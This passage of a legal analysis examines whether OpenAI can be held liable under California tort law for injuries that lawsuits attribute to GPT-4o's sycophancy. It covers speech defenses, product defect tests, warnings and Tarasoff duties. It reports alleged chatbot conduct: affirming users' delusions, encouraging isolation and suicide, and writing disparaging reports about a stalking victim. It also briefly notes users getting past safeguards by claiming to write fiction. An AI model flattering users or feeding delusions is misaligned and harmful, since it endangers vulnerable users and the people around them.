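Conway allowed Character.AI to assert its users' right to receive speech, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had let argue for its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She wrote that the defendants had failed to show "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the output to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how it resembled them.

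Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong because speech consists of stringing words together. FIRE, a free-speech organization, calls the analysis in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* "cursory." Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) urged Conway to let an appeals court consider the question immediately. The case then settled, so her answer remains one trial judge's provisional view.

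### A radio contest, a film, a song and a mushroom book

California courts have been deciding for half a century when words can make someone liable for an injury. Plaintiffs prefer *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the city, and announced his movements on air. Two teenagers racing to find him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability. Reckless driving by young listeners was exactly what the contest made likely, and the First Amendment did not excuse an injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". (Kuhl's summary describes the dead man as a contestant, but he had nothing to do with the contest.)

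Defendants prefer the later cases. In *Olivia N. v. National Broadcasting Co.* (1981), a girl said her attackers had copied a sexual assault from a television film. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), parents blamed their son's suicide on a song. The Court of Appeal rejected both suits. The McCollums would have had to show that the music was "directed and intended" to bring about a listener's imminent suicide and was likely to do so. The court also found their son's death not foreseeable enough for negligence.

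In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying California law, held that the information in the book was not a product, though its paper and ink might be, and that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

### Does a chatbot's reply resemble a broadcast?

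ChatGPT writes each reply for one person, who may have been describing their troubles to it for months, whereas a singer performs the same song for everyone and knows nothing about any particular listener. *McCollum* was partly about "general public dissemination", which doesn't describe a private answer to a message about suicide. The publisher in *Winter* also had an excuse that OpenAI lacks, because someone else wrote the book.

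OpenAI can answer that none of its employees chose the chatbot's words or knew about the conversation, whereas the disc jockey in *Weirum* knew what he was urging people to do. OpenAI's own decisions, about how to train and release a model, were as general as a record company's decision to release an album.

Whether a judge treats the chatbot's reply as ordinary protected speech could matter more than all the research. If it is protected, the family may have to meet the *McCollum* test, which requires intent, and foreseeability would be irrelevant. Evidence of sycophancy would then be of little use, because it tends to show that OpenAI trained a model to please people and was careless about the consequences, not that it intended a death.

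If the judge sees the replies as more like a careless adviser's conversation with a client, the older cases are much less relevant. That seems the better comparison for a reply affirming one man's belief that he is being followed. It works less well for a wrong answer about mushrooms, which ChatGPT might give to anyone who asked.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. When it applies, it bars a claim even if the harm was foreseeable. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), a man bought fatal drugs from a dealer he met on a social networking site. His mother alleged that the site steered users toward groups devoted to narcotics. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim because the harm came from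 what other users had posted.

Chatbot makers will find this defense harder to use, because a service can be liable for its own speech, and ChatGPT's replies come from OpenAI's own model. A company would struggle to argue that a message composed to comfort a particular user only rearranges other people's text.

The First Amendment is the greater threat to the families' claims. It limits damages awards as well as statutes, so a judge who considers the chatbot's replies protected speech could dismiss a claim without considering what OpenAI knew. Kuhl avoided this problem by focusing on features that allegedly harmed children regardless of what they were watching. She compared those features, using an image from *Winter*, to the physical material of a book of Shakespeare's sonnets, not the sonnets themselves.

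A sycophantic reply looks more like speech than product design. The plaintiffs' best response is that sycophancy comes from training and affects a chatbot's answers on subjects as different as poetry and arithmetic. They can say they aren't asking a court to ban an opinion, since the same chatbot will agree with the opposite opinion if the next user holds it. Even so, a rule against affirming delusions would restrict what a chatbot may tell people. The families have an easier argument over ChatGPT's memory or its lack of a limit on very long sessions. But a federal court in Illinois has rejected a suit over the allegedly addictive design of the game platform Roblox, partly because it thought interactive features deserved protection too, according to Goldman.

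In California, a judge can't use a demurrer to strike out part of a claim, so an entire negligence claim survives if any of the facts alleged would support it. This rule helps the plaintiffs, and Kuhl relied on it repeatedly. Some of the allegations before her concerned content that the law probably protected, but she left that question for later.

### Duties that come from statutes

Lawmakers sometimes decide in advance what reasonable care requires. Under California's doctrine of negligence per se, a jury presumes that a defendant was careless if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury and protect people like the victim. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption. The doctrine helps a plaintiff prove breach while relying less on research about what a careful company would have foreseen.

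The families cite Section 401 of the Penal Code, the law on encouraging suicide. It clearly addresses this kind of harm, but it requires the encouragement to be deliberate. Conway remarked in a footnote that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, and a court would probably not treat it as a person who can commit a crime either. Someone at OpenAI would have to have intended the encouragement, and sycophancy research can't prove that.

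Negligence per se also depends on what the legislature allows. Kuhl dismissed such a claim based on California's consumer privacy law because that law bars people from using it to sue under another law. Conway was more lenient and let Garcia rely on a Florida statute about simulated sexual activity with minors, even though neither side had properly explained whether text messages could violate it.

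California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, fits the problem better. Since January 1, 2026, it has required operators to maintain a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring at-risk users to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue under the law itself.

The law came too late to set the standard of care for the injuries of 2024 and 2025. In later cases, OpenAI may dispute whether ChatGPT is a "companion", since the law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. That argument would be awkward because OpenAI wrote in 2024 about users forming bonds with its model.

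## Does a sycophantic chatbot fail the tests for defective design?

A product can have a design defect even if every unit came out exactly as its maker intended. The plaintiffs in the coordinated proceeding say ChatGPT has such a defect. They object to its "sycophantic design" and lack of safety features, according to the National Law Review.

The claim depends on whether the court treats ChatGPT as a product, and Judge Kuhl's ruling on social media weighs against doing so. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that social media should be treated as a product, partly because product liability gives companies a reason to anticipate dangers and design around them. Mondaq reported that, as of early 2026, courts had not adopted any general theory of what makes a chatbot defective. If Judge Schulman allows the claims, he will start with two tests that the California Supreme Court set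 out in a case about a construction machine.

In August 1970, Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader at the University of California, Santa Cruz. He was raising lumber on a steep slope when coworkers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. Barker said the loader should have had seat belts, a roll bar and outriggers, which are arms that steady a machine against the ground. The manufacturer said Barker had used it on terrain it wasn't built for.

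In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.*, Tobriner (1978) reversed a jury verdict for the manufacturer because the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test. A plaintiff can prove that a design is defective under either of two tests. The design is defective under the consumer-expectations test if the product "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect", and under the risk-benefit test if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits.

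### What an ordinary user would expect

Zane Shamblin started using ChatGPT for help with homework. His family alleges that it later encouraged him to isolate himself from other people (McGuireWoods, 2025). Few people would expect that from a homework tool, and his family can argue this without an engineer's testimony or proof of what OpenAI knew. Foreseeability matters here only to how he used the product, which must have been a use that OpenAI intended or could reasonably have foreseen.

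Tobriner noted that plaintiffs can often satisfy the consumer-expectations test with circumstantial evidence, which in a chatbot case would be the chat log, even when nobody can identify the specific fault. This also helps the plaintiffs answer the objection that no expert can isolate the part of a chatbot that causes flattery and show it to a jury. An expert can't do this because the chatbot's replies come from billions of numbers that the company adjusts together during training, rather than from a single line of code.

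OpenAI will probably argue that the consumer expectations test doesn't apply to a product as complicated as a chatbot. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver whose ankles were badly injured in a collision blamed a wheel that had broken loose and smashed the floor into her feet. Justice Baxter reserved the test for cases in which everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be. The test would therefore cover a car that explodes at a stoplight, but not a wheel that breaks loose in a particular crash, because few people know how well the wheel should hold up.

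A chatbot that encourages suicide seems closer to the exploding car. One that feeds delusions is a harder case, because many of the replies that feed them would look harmless to someone who hadn't read the rest of the conversation. ChatGPT was also less than three years old when these injuries happened, so jurors have limited experience to draw on. Still, a manufacturer that wants to rule out the test before trial has to show that it cannot apply. The California Court of Appeal (2017) revived a suit over a forklift because the defendants had not shown this.

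Publicity could weaken this argument over time, because people who have read that chatbots flatter their users may no longer expect anything better. A jury could still find the design defective under the risk-benefit test. Tobriner cited an earlier case about a power mower with an unguarded hole, which a jury could find defective even though anyone could see the danger.

### Weighing the risks against the benefits

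Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how serious and how likely the danger was. They also consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. Once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. The court put that burden on manufacturers because they have most of the technical information.

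That would help the families a good deal, since OpenAI knows far more than they do about how it could have trained GPT-4o. But they would first have to show that the sycophantic design caused the injury, which may be the hardest part of the case.

Jurors may also use hindsight. They are judging the product, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose if the design turns out to have been unsafe. The families could therefore use studies published after the injuries. OpenAI could respond with the *Gilead* decision, in which Groban wrote that courts evaluate defect claims on the scientific evidence available when the product was distributed. But the case he cited, *Carlin*, was about warnings.

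Plaintiffs can also use later improvements to the product as evidence more easily under strict liability. California generally bars them from using a defendant's later safety measures to prove negligence, but the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. The families could therefore show a jury how much less sycophantic OpenAI's next model was.

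### Foreseeable misuse

OpenAI has said that Adam Raine broke its rules for using ChatGPT. The manufacturer in *Barker* argued similarly that its loader wasn't meant for steep ground. The trial judge wrongly told jurors to consider only the loader's "intended use", when they should have considered any use that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

A ban in the terms of use therefore doesn't settle whether a use was foreseeable, particularly when OpenAI itself instructed the model on how to talk to people in distress. OpenAI has a better argument about users who deliberately get around a safeguard, for example by claiming to be writing a novel. But people had been sharing such tricks since soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, and a jury could find them foreseeable too.

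Misuse is a weaker defense to the claims about delusions. By his account, Michael Lines didn't have to trick ChatGPT into affirming his beliefs.

### Alternative designs and negligent design

Courts in some other states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which generally requires a plaintiff to show that "a reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. In California, a safer alternative is one of the factors that jurors weigh, and the plaintiff doesn't have to produce one. Under the Restatement rule, the danger itself must be foreseeable, so the date of the research matters more than under *Barker*. Proposing "a less agreeable chatbot" would probably be too vague. A plaintiff would need to identify a change in training or in the app and show that the changed chatbot would still have been useful.

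Plaintiffs in California can also claim negligent design, in which the jury judges the company's conduct. In *Gilead*, Chief Justice Guerrero summarized the test as weighing the likelihood and gravity of the harm against the burden of a design that would avoid it. She relied on Justice Chin's 2001 opinion in *Merrill v. Navegar, Inc.* In that case, survivors and victims' families sued the maker of two of the weapons a gunman carried when he killed eight people at 101 California Street in San Francisco in 1993.

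The plaintiffs said they were suing for ordinary negligence, arguing that the company should never have sold the general public a gun so well suited to mass killing. Chin found that this was in essence a claim that the gun's risks outweighed its benefits. At the time, a California statute protected gun makers from such claims, so the plaintiffs lost. The legislature has since repealed the statute, which never applied to software.

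The court's reasoning could still work against the chatbot plaintiffs. If they allege that OpenAI was careless to release GPT-4o to the public, a judge may decide that the claim is really about the model's design. If the judge also treats ChatGPT as a product, the plaintiffs would have to prove a defect.

### Putting numbers on reasonable care

In 1947 a federal judge, Learned Hand, turned the same balancing into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner is negligent if they skip a precaution when B is less than P times L.

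Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, and its sycophancy adds a one-in-a-million chance that each will suffer a serious injury. If each of the ten expected injuries causes a loss of $10 million, the expected harm is $100 million. A precaution that would prevent all of it for $30 million is well worth taking, and a company that skips it is careless.

If the added risk is one in ten million, the company should expect one injury and $10 million in harm. Now the precaution costs three times as much as it saves, and the company can reasonably do without it. The answer changes at three in ten million. It also changes if the precaution works badly, or if it makes the chatbot less valuable to everyone else:

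| Added risk per user | Effect of the precaution | Harm prevented | Total burden | Careless to skip it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | Prevents all the harm | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
| One in ten million | Prevents all the harm | $10 million | $30 million | No |
| One in a million | Prevents a quarter of the harm | $25 million | $30 million | No |
| One in a million | Prevents all the harm, but each user loses $8 of value | $100 million | $110 million | No |

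These figures are all invented, but they show why the number of users matters. Retraining a model costs roughly the same whether ten million or 700 million people use it, while the expected harm grows with every user.

The formula uses the probability that a reasonable company would have estimated at the time. For example, if the evidence in 2024 pointed to a risk of one in ten million, and researchers later found that it had been one in a million, the company was not careless in skipping the precaution. But a jury using hindsight under *Barker* could still find the design defective.

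### What OpenAI could have changed

OpenAI could have left users' thumbs-up clicks out of the training for GPT-4o's April 2025 update, or given them less weight. That might have prevented the worst of the flattery, but GPT-4o had responded badly to users' delusions even before the update.

A company can also train a model specifically not to flatter users. In August 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google gave language models a short round of extra training on artificial examples in which the correct answer did not depend on the user's opinion. Afterward, the models were noticeably less likely to repeat users' views. The method was inexpensive, and they published it nine months before GPT-4o's launch. However, they tested it on opinions and simple arithmetic, so it is uncertain how much it would have helped someone in a crisis.

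The best evidence that OpenAI could have built a less sycophantic model than GPT-4o is GPT-5, which it released on August 7, 2025. GPT-5's system card included the sycophancy tests that OpenAI had promised in May. On those tests, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In an early sample of real conversations, GPT-5 was sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75 percent less often with paying users. That October, OpenAI had mental-health professionals grade replies to difficult conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. An updated GPT-5 gave between 39 and 52 percent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

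These are OpenAI's own measurements of bad replies, not of injuries. The outside test in *JAMA Psychiatry* left the size of GPT-5's advantage uncertain. OpenAI can also say that it didn't yet know how to achieve these reductions when it trained GPT-4o. GPT-5 came out two days after the Soelberg deaths and after most of the other injuries in the suits.

Testing for sycophancy before release was possible earlier, and it costs very little compared with training a model. But a test prevents harm only if it detects the problem and the company acts on the result. The standard sycophancy tests missed the problem in Williams's experiment. A useful test would have needed long conversations with simulated users who were delusional or suicidal.

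The Raines complain that OpenAI never stopped Adam's conversations. Stopping them would have been technically simple, but it might not have been safer, since it could have left him alone in a crisis. Anthropic lets some versions of Claude end abusive conversations, but tells them not to when a user may be about to hurt themselves or someone else. The manufacturer in *Barker* made a similar argument against seat belts, saying they would have stopped an operator from getting out quickly.

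Redirecting the conversation avoids some of that danger. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to a slower model that reasons before it answers. This depends on software detecting distress, and OpenAI's moderation system allegedly failed to detect any in Adam's last photograph.

Limits on session length don't require the software to recognize anything. Microsoft limited sessions to five turns in February 2023, when its Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model, was behaving strangely in long conversations. It started loosening the limit within days, after users asked for longer chats. OpenAI therefore had an example of a working limit, and evidence that users disliked it, more than a year before it launched GPT-4o. A limit would also interrupt a programmer or a novelist, and a determined user could open a new chat.

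That makes memory important too, since a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can continue a delusion from one session to the next. Turning memory off for users with repeated warning signs would be much less of a burden than removing it for everyone, but there is little evidence on how well it would work.

The plaintiffs have the most support for two of these changes, better training and realistic testing. Both leave the product largely intact, and OpenAI has since adopted versions of them.

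### What users would have lost

When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users were furious. Some said the new model was cold, and others described the change as losing a friend. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Users protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although the company said only 0.1 percent of its users still chose it each day.

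OpenAI can use these protests to show that GPT-4o's personality had value. Jurors have to consider what a safer design would take away from users, and lonely people may have benefited from a chatbot that was kind to them. Even 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's users is several hundred thousand people.

The protests are less useful as evidence that sycophancy itself was a benefit, because users also missed GPT-4o's writing style and the routines they had built around it. Some of those who missed it most may have been dependent on it, a risk OpenAI had described in 2024. A user may also like a chatbot that keeps agreeing that he is being followed, even if this harms him.

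The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if a company could remove a chatbot's flattery and keep its warmth. OpenAI made GPT-5 friendlier about a week after launch and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. But in 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues at Oxford trained five language models to sound warmer and found that the models then made more mistakes and agreed with more of their users' false beliefs, especially when the users said they were sad. OpenAI could fairly present this as evidence of a trade-off between making a chatbot warm and keeping it from being sycophantic.

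However, a popular chatbot can still fail the consumer-expectations test. Justia's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* explains, in its notes on California's standard jury instruction, that a product can fail this test even if the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

### A safer product that the company held back

In the Gilead case, the plaintiffs alleged that the company knew of a safer design and didn't sell it. Gilead won approval for TDF, an HIV drug, in 2001, then compared it with a newer drug, TAF, in a two-week trial of 30 people. The plaintiffs said the trial confirmed that TAF worked just as well at a much lower dose, with less risk to the kidneys and bones. Gilead stopped developing TAF in 2004 and didn't resume until 2010. TAF reached the market in 2015, two years before the patent on TDF expired, and the plaintiffs alleged that Gilead had delayed it to protect its profits.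 Gilead denied knowing that TAF was safer.

Six of the seven justices ruled for Gilead in August 2026. *California Supreme Court Rules for Gilead* (Stempel, 2026) reported that the decision rejected a "duty to innovate". Justice Groban reasoned that a drug company can't reliably know from a small early trial that a new drug is safer, so it can't foresee that a delay will hurt anyone. Any harm would also depend on later trials, regulators and doctors' choices. Justice Evans dissented, arguing that a jury should decide what Gilead knew and that the majority had given drug companies "sweeping immunity".

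The decision is fairly narrow. Its reasoning depends heavily on the fact that TAF had not completed large-scale testing or won approval, according to Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* (2026). Groban left the question open for other industries, although he worried that carmakers might be sued for not introducing automatic braking sooner.

The Gilead plaintiffs had also conceded that TDF wasn't defective, while the chatbot plaintiffs have made no such concession. Groban confirmed that a plaintiff can still prove negligent design by pointing to a better alternative. A family that argued only that OpenAI should have released GPT-5 sooner would probably lose, but one that argues GPT-4o was defective can use GPT-5 to show that a better design was possible.

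OpenAI may cite the court's skepticism about small, early studies, since Moore's test used only ten messages. But the company didn't need a regulator's approval or a doctor's prescription to change its model, and in April 2025 it restored an older version in about a day.

TDF stayed on sale after TAF arrived, and the plaintiffs admitted that some patients preferred TDF. GPT-4o also stayed available to subscribers for six months after GPT-5's launch. Anyone injured by GPT-4o during those months could point to GPT-5 as a less sycophantic model that OpenAI was already selling in the same app. OpenAI would have to persuade a jury that customers' attachment to GPT-4o justified keeping it available.

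## When must a company warn, and whom?

OpenAI could more easily defend keeping GPT-4o on sale if it had warned subscribers how the model might harm them. Under American law, manufacturers must generally warn users about hidden dangers in their products. "Duty to warn" also refers to a different rule, under which someone who learns that a person is dangerous may have to protect the likely victim. Research on sycophancy helps mainly with claims about product warnings, because a company's duty to protect a victim usually depends on what it knew about a particular user.

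### What a product warning has to do

Under California's standard jury instructions, a company is strictly liable for failing to warn of a risk if the risk was "known or knowable" and posed a substantial danger in some foreseeable use or misuse, ordinary users were unlikely to recognize it, and the lack of an adequate warning helped cause the injury. In a negligence claim, jurors also ask whether a reasonable company would have given the warning.

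A well-designed product can still need a warning, as many medicines do. The plaintiffs could win on this claim even if jurors decide that GPT-4o's benefits outweighed its risks. If Judge Schulman rules that ChatGPT isn't a product, they could still argue that a careful company would have warned the people using its service.

A warning on the label may not be enough if the company undermines it. The antibiotic Chloromycetin occasionally destroyed a patient's ability to make blood cells, and its label disclosed the risk. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), the Supreme Court of California held that jurors could still hold the manufacturer liable because it had promoted the drug so heavily that doctors discounted the danger. A chatbot that sounds like a wise and devoted friend could undermine a printed warning in much the same way.

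ChatGPT has long displayed a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit in May 2025, partly because of notices like this. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued after ChatGPT invented an embezzlement accusation against him in answer to a journalist's question. OpenAI (2023) had replied that the journalist knew the accusation was false and had spread it "over OpenAI's repeated warnings".

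That defense fits sycophancy less well. An invented accusation is the sort of mistake the notice describes, and a journalist can check it. But a man who thinks strangers are following him doesn't learn from the notice that the chatbot tends to agree with its users, or that its agreement is no evidence that he is right. He may even believe he is checking his suspicion by asking ChatGPT.

OpenAI wrote about emotional dependence in its August 2024 system card, but few people using ChatGPT for recipes or homework would have seen that or Sharma's paper. Drug makers can usually meet their duty by warning doctors, who are supposed to pass the information on to patients. OpenAI has no such intermediary, so it can't assume that a technical document will reach the user.

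OpenAI's posts about sycophancy in April and May 2025 reached more people, through the press. But they described a bad update that the company had already withdrawn, so some readers may have concluded that the problem was over.

### Obvious dangers

A company doesn't have to warn people about obvious dangers. In *Bojorquez v. House of Toys* (1976), a California appeals court refused to require a warning on a slingshot, noting that people had known since David fought Goliath that slingshots could kill.

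OpenAI could argue that everyone knows chatbots sometimes produce nonsense. Many users probably did know that in 2024, but fewer would have guessed that months of agreeable conversation might help convince someone that he had a divine mission, as Michael Lines alleges. The defense should work better against claims over recent injuries, which followed more news coverage of the risk.

The argument that the danger was obvious is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's other arguments. The company would struggle to persuade jurors that the danger was obvious to a 16-year-old but unforeseeable to its own researchers.

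### Would a warning have changed anything?

The plaintiffs must also show that a better warning would have made a difference. In *Motus v. Pfizer*, a widow argued the maker of the antidepressant Zoloft should have warned more strongly about suicide. Her husband's doctor had not relied on the company's warnings when he prescribed the drug, and she had no evidence that stronger ones would have changed his decision. The federal courts rejected her claim in 2001 and on appeal in 2004. The trial judge would not presume, under California law, that people follow the warnings they receive.

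People who never read a label have a similar problem. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin, and he developed Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can damage the brain. The package warned of the syndrome in English, and she had not asked anyone to translate it. The Supreme Court of California held that the maker didn't have to add a Spanish warning, and that she couldn't sue over the wording of a label she had never read. A chatbot user who ignored every notice would face the same objection, unless the complaint was that the notices were too easy to miss.

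Delusion makes causation even harder to prove, because a man who believes that powerful people are trying to silence him may treat a warning as part of the plot. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a complaint that Edelson PC filed in April 2026 for a pseudonymous plaintiff, describes something like this. It alleges that her former boyfriend came to believe, with ChatGPT's encouragement, that he had found a cure for sleep apnea. When OpenAI suspended his account, he complained that it had "accused" him. He also wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but that after thousands of hours it had recognized his findings and scored him "a level 10 in sanity".

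A warning in the summer of 2025 would probably have done little for Lines. One that appeared before his belief became fixed might have worked better. He was still asking whether he was "in a crazy delusion" when GPT-4o reassured him. If he had seen a warning then that the model tends to confirm what users already believe, he might have asked someone else. There isn't much evidence either way. Warnings helped only modestly in Chandra's simulation, which involved no real people.

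Relatives may have been better placed to heed a warning. Parents who thought of ChatGPT as a homework tool might have asked more questions if OpenAI had told them that teenagers were confiding in it about suicide. Doe noticed the change in her former boyfriend and urged him to see a professional.

A recent decision might also make causation easier to prove. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a patient sued the maker of a device for electroconvulsive therapy. The Supreme Court of California held that she could prove causation by showing that her doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. If courts applied a similar test to chatbots, a family might not have to prove what a delusional user would have done. But the decision concerned warnings that pass through doctors, and courts might not extend it to chatbots.

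### Warnings after release

Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a company that learns of a danger after people have started using its product must warn them if a reasonable seller would. The risk has to be substantial, and serious enough to justify the burden of a warning. The seller must also be able to identify the users, reasonably assume that they don't know of the danger, and reach them with a warning they can act on.

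California courts treat a manufacturer's conduct after a sale as a matter of negligence. In *Lunghi v. Clark Equipment* (1984), which arose after a loader crushed a worker to death, an appeals court held that a manufacturer could be negligent in how it handled machines it had already sold, even apart from how it had designed them.

The usual excuses for not warning customers after a sale hardly apply to OpenAI. Tracing the owner of an old loader can be difficult and expensive, but OpenAI can show every user a message the next time they open the app. It can also change the model on its own servers without users having to do anything.

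On August 4, 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had fallen short in recognizing signs of delusion and emotional dependency, and it started suggesting breaks to people in long sessions. The next day, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself. A suggestion to take a break is a poor substitute for a warning because it doesn't tell the user what the danger is.

California's most relevant decision on outdated warnings is *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017). In 2007 a pregnant woman took terbutaline, an asthma drug, to prevent early labor, and she later blamed it for injuring her twins' brains before birth. The drug was a generic copy of Brethine, which Novartis had stopped making in 2001, when it sold the rights to another company. Federal law required makers of generic versions to copy the brand-name label, and the twins alleged that Novartis should have added a warning to that label before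 the sale.

The Supreme Court of California allowed the claim. It reasoned that Novartis could foresee that a deficient label would harm people taking the generic drug, since the generic manufacturer couldn't change the wording on its own, and that the next owner might leave the label as it was. Three justices disagreed on the last point and thought it unfair to hold a company responsible for a label it had given up years earlier. The majority did not require Novartis to keep updating the label after it sold the rights. The alleged negligence was its failure to correct the label while it still controlled the wording.

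OpenAI has a weaker excuse than Novartis, because it never gave up control of ChatGPT. If OpenAI kept the notice it had written for an earlier model after learning that GPT-4o could encourage delusions, *T.H.* suggests that later injuries were a foreseeable result. The decision might also help people injured by another company's app that runs on an OpenAI model, if OpenAI told the developer too little about the risks. But a developer can write its own warnings, and the court relied heavily on the fact that the generic manufacturer couldn't.

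### *Tarasoff* and the duty to protect a victim

In the summer of 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff, who was away in Brazil. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then told the staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

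Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), Justice Tobriner ruled for them on the question of duty. He held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they realize, or by professional standards should realize, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They might do so by warning the victim or calling the police. A later statute limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Most states now recognize some version of the duty, according to Fortune (2026).

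The campus police had no duty to warn Tarasoff, even though they had heard about the threat and spoken to Poddar. They had no special relationship with either Tarasoff or Poddar, and knowing about the danger was not enough to create a duty. OpenAI can similarly argue that a flag on a user's account does not by itself create a duty to warn.

*Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980) limited the duty further. The county had custody of a teenage offender who said he would kill a child in his neighborhood if released, but didn't say which one. The county let him go home to his mother without warning anyone, and within a day he had killed a five-year-old boy. The Supreme Court of California held, over Tobriner's dissent, that the county had no duty to warn the police, the neighbors or even the mother, because the threat identified no particular victim. The court also doubted that general warnings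 would do much good.

The same court took a broader view of a university's duty in *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2018). In 2009 a UCLA student stabbed his classmate Katherine Rosen in a chemistry lab. He had been hearing voices and believed that other students were insulting him. The university knew about his condition and had been treating him. The court held that a university has a special relationship with its students and must take reasonable care to protect them from foreseeable violence in class. Whether UCLA should have foreseen this attack was a question about the facts of the case.

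The duty depended on Rosen's relationship with the university as one of its students, and it didn't extend to the general public. If the student who attacked her had attacked a stranger in the street, the stranger would have needed a different argument.

### Does OpenAI have a special relationship with its users?

In *Regents*, the court looked for a relationship in which one party depends on another that has some control over its safety. The relationship should also have clear boundaries, so that the duty is not owed to everyone. Such a relationship often benefits the party who owes the duty.

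OpenAI's relationship with its users has some of these features. Each user has an account, many pay, and OpenAI wrote in 2024 that some might come to depend on the model. The company can read flagged conversations, change how the model responds and close an account. But it doesn't house its users, as a university may house its students, and most of them want help with their work. Lonely or suicidal users have the strongest argument that such a relationship exists.

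The families would still have to deal with *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, a 24-year-old, killed himself after seeking counseling from his church's pastors. The Supreme Court of California refused to require counselors who aren't licensed therapists to refer suicidal people for psychiatric treatment. It worried that such a duty would discourage people from offering help. A judge might see ChatGPT as another unlicensed counselor. But OpenAI sells subscriptions, and the families say that its chatbot made matters worse, so they have much less need to show a special relationship.

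For victims who never used ChatGPT, the relevant relationship is OpenAI's with the dangerous user. OpenAI can cut off that person's access, but it cannot commit anyone to a hospital. Its staff have usually never met the user and may not be trained to assess violence. Even so, the law professor Eugene Volokh, in Reason's *Will Your "Smart" Devices and AI Apps Have a Legal Duty*, calls a *Tarasoff* duty for AI therapy programs "legally plausible", because judges created the original rule and could extend it. The argument is stronger for an app sold as a therapist than for a general chatbot.

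### *Doe v. OpenAI*

If Doe can prove her allegations, a court would have several reasons to find a duty. She says that GPT-4o told her former boyfriend he was under surveillance, treated her concern for him as manipulation, and wrote dozens of official-looking psychological reports about her. One scored his "integrity" at 96 percent and hers at 26. He sent the reports to her family, friends and clients.

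On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated his account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". It rejected his appeal that day, saying it had carefully reviewed the account. The next day it apologized for a mistake and restored his access. He then sent the safety team a series of frantic emails, one linking to a report that named Doe. A member of the team answered with advice about logging in.

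Doe wrote to OpenAI on November 13. She called the man her stalker, said ChatGPT was feeding his delusions, and asked the company to ban him permanently. A support employee called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she says she heard nothing more. The threats of physical harm began the following month. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

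Two of these facts may help OpenAI. The flag concerned weapons, not stalking, and the man wrote constantly about breathing and suffocation, so a reviewer might reasonably have thought the software had misread him. Doe's message described harassment and unpredictable behavior, but no threat to kill her. She alleges that the chat logs named his targets and that one conversation was titled "Violence list expansion", but she had not seen the logs when she sued.

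Doe would also have learned little from a *Tarasoff* warning, because she already knew the man was dangerous. She wanted OpenAI to stop supplying him with ChatGPT. Her first claim is therefore for negligent entrustment, the rule that makes someone liable for lending a car to a driver they know is drunk. The claim is based on OpenAI's own act of restoring his account, so she may not have to prove a special relationship. She must still persuade a court that giving someone access to software is enough like lending them a car.

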